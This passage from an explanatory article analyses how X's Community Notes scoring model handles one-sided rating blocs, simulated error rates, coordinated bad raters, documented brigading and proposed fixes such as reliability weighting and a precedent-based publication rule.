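X also filters the raters. If fewer than two thirds of a rater's ratings match the outcomes, the model drops that rater and scores the notes again. *Community Notes by X*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that raters must then both say what they believe and predict what others will say. A rater who concentrates on predicting the outcome adds no independent judgement.

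### One-sided support and one-sided opposition

A small example shows how the model treats a bloc. Suppose a note has 100 honest raters on each side, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, and that the overall mean plus leniency is 0.4 for everyone. Without the penalties, which change the scores only slightly here, the best fit is

$$i_n=\frac{R_++R_-}{2}-0.4,\qquad f_n=R_+-R_-$$

where *R*₊ and *R*₋ are the average ratings on the two sides. Each side counts equally, however many raters it has. The table adds a bloc of 500 accounts that the model has already placed on the positive side.

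| Note | Helpful, positive side | Helpful, negative side | Helpful, all ratings | Helpfulness score | Viewpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor note | 20% | 20% | 20% | −0.20 | 0 |
| Poor note, bloc in favour | 87% | 20% | 77% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Good note | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Good note, bloc against | 15% | 90% | 26% | 0.13 | −0.75 |

A simple majority would approve the poor note once the bloc supported it. The bridging model attributes most of that support to viewpoint and rejects the note. Even a million accounts on the positive side could raise the note's helpfulness only to 0.20, because they can't raise its average on the other side.

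Bridging protects much less against opposition. The good note needs support from both sides, so a bloc on one side can stop it. In this example, about 30 hostile accounts, or 13 per cent of the ratings, would push its score below 0.40, whereas a simple majority would withstand hostile accounts that made up to 44 per cent of the ratings.

The example assumes that people disagree along a single dimension. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) defend that assumption in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. They point out that one dimension explains more than 83 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that adding dimensions risks fitting noise because most raters have rated only a tiny fraction of the notes.

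In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested the assumption on 212.9 million real ratings. They found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Including it improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third line added little. This test provides stronger evidence than the analogy with Congress.

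The second line also matters for which notes the public sees. Among heavily rated notes that barely divide raters politically, X publishes 71.5 per cent of those neutral on the second line and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. But the notes furthest from neutral get the same low helpfulness score when the model includes both lines, so adding the second line wouldn't by itself get them published. Some of them may be less helpful.

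### Helpful notes that stay hidden

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew each note's true helpfulness. They report four error rates. Their "infiltration rate" concerns notes and is unrelated to the infiltration share.

| Error rate | Definition | Result when every rater rates every note |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay unpublished | 1.3% |
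| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 2.7% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 0.5% |

The last column comes from a test with 2,000 notes and 2,000 honest raters. The main tests had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, which were spread as unevenly as on the real platform. The average note in the main tests therefore had about 92 ratings, compared with 2,000 in the smaller test.

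With these realistic ratings, suppression was above 40 per cent in every condition tested, even though all raters were honest. The paper's discussion gives a slightly lower figure, 30 to 40 per cent, for the mildest condition. Suppression rose above 80 per cent when raters differed widely in leniency. Pollution reached almost 80 per cent when the notes were highly polarised. Infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20 per cent, so anyone looking only at those two rates would think the system worked well.

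High pollution doesn't necessarily mean that the published notes are bad, because a note in the simulation is "unhelpful" if its true values miss the publication thresholds, even narrowly. With no bad raters and no polarisation, the published notes were on average only about 1 per cent less helpful than the notes that deserved publication.

The high suppression rate is harder to dismiss, and the real data suggest a cause. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If the note's *k* real ratings average *r̄* after the model subtracts the overall mean, leniency and viewpoint, its score is

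$$i_n=\bar r\,\frac{k}{k+9}$$

A note with an average rating of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach a score of 0.40. With 20 ratings and the same average, it scores 0.34 and stays hidden.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 real notes that passed every core test except the helpfulness threshold. About a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Many will never get more, since 44 per cent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

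Small language communities have the same problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 7.8 per cent of Greek notes, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent, so the shortfall seems to come from a lack of raters and not from how the model treats Greek notes.

Honest raters may also avoid difficult work. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that 9.3 per cent of the posts easiest to fact-check received a public note, compared with 5.0 per cent of the hardest. False claims that are hard to check are therefore more likely to go uncorrected, even if nobody interferes.

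### What bad raters can do

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who give low ratings to helpful notes and otherwise rate honestly. Their ratings of helpful notes are false votes. In the simulation, these raters know which notes are truly helpful, so they are as well informed as the worst-case attackers in the majority calculations.

Bad raters come in two types. Indiscriminate bad raters mark down every helpful note, whatever its viewpoint. Coordinated bad raters mark down helpful notes from one side only, as partisans might do to protect their own side's posts.

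| | Indiscriminate | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Notes they mark down | All helpful notes | Helpful notes from one side |
| Share of raters at which the system breaks down | About 12% | About 20% |
| Effect | All helpful notes stay hidden | All helpful notes from the targeted side stay hidden |

At the breakdown point, the few notes that the system still publishes are unhelpful. Under a coordinated attack, the share of the targeted side's notes that it publishes falls from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent, while the other side's notes are almost unaffected. A sudden drop on one side could alert the platform, but only if it knows which side each note belongs to, and the model's estimates of viewpoint become less accurate during an attack.

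Raters who don't coordinate do more damage, probably in part because each of them casts more false votes. Coordinated raters rate half of the helpful notes honestly, so when they make up 20 per cent of raters, only about 10 per cent of all ratings on helpful notes are false. That is close to the 12 per cent at which indiscriminate raters break the system.

The viewpoint term probably contributes too. When raters mark down only one side's notes, this term can account for some of the low ratings, which partly protects the notes' helpfulness scores. It can't do this when raters mark down helpful notes on both sides, so those ratings lower the helpfulness scores more.

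The 20 per cent figure applies when honest raters are not polarised and choose which notes to rate regardless of viewpoint. When Truong and colleagues varied both conditions, the share of coordinated bad raters needed to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes ranged from 5 to 19 per cent. Polarisation lowered the share needed, and so did a general tendency to rate mainly one's own side's notes or mainly the other side's.

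The filter that drops unreliable raters doesn't prevent this. It removes most indiscriminate bad raters while they are few, but fails when they make up about 12 per cent of raters, because they then influence the outcomes that the filter uses to judge them. When bad raters coordinate, most of the people the filter removes are honest.

Truong and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the filter failing. Their supplementary tests count against that explanation, because the results were much the same with the filter switched off. A better filter might help, but this one seems to make little difference above or below the threshold.

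These thresholds are shares of raters, which can differ greatly from shares of ratings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings and found that a fifth of raters cast about four fifths of them. If bad raters were as active as the average member of that fifth, 3 per cent of raters would cast 12 per cent of all ratings. Nudo and colleagues also found that the most active raters are more polarised than the rest. When they reran X's algorithm without some of these raters, they found that the outcomes of many notes depended on a few dozen people.

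People do try to suppress notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, which asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note under one of its posts as not helpful. The note had already been rated helpful, and it lost that status about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another one. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers changed the result. But subscribers who rated the note down only because they were asked to were casting false votes, even though they are real people.

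### Comparison with a simple majority

A simple majority of voters with a competence of 0.8 can withstand always-wrong accounts casting up to 37.5 per cent of the vote. The lower figures for Community Notes, 12 and 20 per cent, are not directly comparable because they measure something different. A simple majority fails when wrong votes outnumber right ones, whereas a bad rater in Community Notes only has to bring a note's score below a demanding threshold. The 37.5 per cent figure is also a share of votes rather than raters, and it assumes that all votes are on the same question and that the voters' competence is known.

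Truong and colleagues did not apply a simple majority to their data, but their settings allow a rough comparison. In the tests with bad raters, about 93 per cent of honest raters would rate a note helpful if it had a true helpfulness of exactly 0.40 and a neutral viewpoint. A simple majority would therefore approve the note until almost half of its ratings came from bad raters. A simple majority would also approve every note with a helpfulness above about 0.08. Those notes make up 63 per cent of the total, and more than 40 per cent of them would not deserve publication.

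A head count as strict as the 0.40 threshold would have to require about 93 per cent helpful ratings, so it would reject even the best notes once more than 7 per cent of raters were bad. The low breakdown points in the simulation therefore come largely from the high standard set for notes, and a head count with the same standard would be at least as fragile.

The standard risks leaving out good notes to avoid showing bad ones. Like supermajority rules, which protect the status quo, Community Notes shows no note when the ratings are inconclusive. This default also helps anyone who wants a false post to stay uncorrected.

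### Defences outside the simulation

The strongest objection to Truong and colleagues is that they tested the core model, while X runs further defences around it. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a search for groups of accounts that rate together, a model that predicts which notes are likely to lose their status, and a waiting period to collect more ratings on notes provisionally rated helpful. X also scores notes with additional models for particular topics and groups of raters. In late 2025 it added another model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes after fewer ratings.

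Raters must also meet stricter requirements than people who press a like button. They need an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record. A verified phone number costs little to get, but the six-month wait rules out accounts created for a single campaign.

These defences could raise the breakdown points considerably, but no published test shows by how much. Selvam and colleagues (2026), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that a few ratings could flip some notes, and they report that X has deployed mitigations.

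### Giving better raters more influence

Once the core model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint, it gives every rater the same influence on a note's helpfulness. Goyal and colleagues propose to change this by replacing *iₙ* in the model with *ρᵤiₙ*, where *ρᵤ* measures how strongly a rater responds to helpfulness. If *dᵤₙ* is a rating after the model subtracts the overall mean, leniency and viewpoint, the note's score becomes

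$$i_n=\frac{\sum_u \rho_u d_{un}}{\sum_u \rho_u^2+\lambda}$$

where λ comes from the penalty. A rater who marks every note helpful, or follows a party line and nothing else, ends up with a low *ρᵤ* and little influence.

The benefit depends on how much *ρᵤ* varies between raters. If it is 0.5 for half of them and 1.5 for the other half, equal weighting needs 25 per cent more ratings to reach the same precision. On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the weighted version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the core model to estimate helpfulness equally well. When Goyal and colleagues added coordinated false ratings to the data, the weighted version's scores for the targeted notes also moved much less than the core model's.

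This could get good notes published sooner and make them harder to suppress. But nobody knows the notes' true helpfulness, so "equally well" here means close to the score the same notes get after many ratings. Like other reputation systems, the method is also vulnerable to accounts that build up a good record before they cheat. Goyal and colleagues claim protection only against simple attacks.

### Publishing by precedent

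Laprevotte proposes a way to publish notes that the core model holds back for lack of ratings. The rule compares the evidence for a new note with the evidence that earlier notes had when X published them. It records eight figures, four for each side of the viewpoint line:

- the total weight of favourable ratings;
- the total weight of unfavourable ratings;
- the number of ratings;
- the number of ratings from people far from the centre.

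To qualify, a new note must have evidence at least as strong on all eight figures as that of each of at least five published notes. It must also have a minimum level of support, and no note that X rejected may have evidence at least as strong as the new note's on all eight figures. The new note must still pass these tests after the rule adds one imaginary hostile rating of the greatest possible weight to either side.

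The rule adds up evidence instead of averaging it, so an extra favourable rating can never disqualify a note. In the core model, a rating that is only mildly favourable can disqualify a note close to the threshold.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It selected 75.4 per cent of the notes that X published and another 35,945 that X did not. For notes that both selected, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Laprevotte checked quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, which avoids the bias of raters who choose what to rate. These raters found 85.8 per cent of the additional notes helpful, about the same as for notes that only X published (86.5 per cent). For notes that both selected, the figure was 92.0 per cent.

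Laprevotte suggests using the rule alongside X's system, so that a note appears if either one approves it. An attacker then has to defeat both to suppress a note, but has to satisfy only one to promote it. The table shows the effect of adding hostile or favourable ratings from established accounts to 10,000 notes of each kind.

| Accounts added | Published notes suppressed, core model | Published notes suppressed, with precedent | Pending notes promoted, core model | Pending notes promoted, with precedent |
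|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 78.7% | 18.3% | 48.0% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 66.5% | 69.3% |

In the core model, almost a quarter of published notes can each be suppressed by a single rating, so many of them must be barely above the threshold. Precedent helps most against such small attacks and makes hardly any difference in either direction against 20 accounts.

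These figures probably overstate the danger on the real platform, because they come from Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, which leaves out X's further defences. The test also gives the attacking accounts the greatest possible weight under the precedent rule but not in the core model, which makes the precedent rule look somewhat worse by comparison.

A stricter version accepts a note only if it would still qualify without its strongest favourable rating. Five accounts can then promote 11.9 per cent of pending notes instead of 17.7 per cent, but one account can suppress 8.3 per cent of published notes instead of 5.6 per cent. The stricter version also adds only 19,927 notes, and its median lead over X falls from 0.9 hours to about ten minutes.
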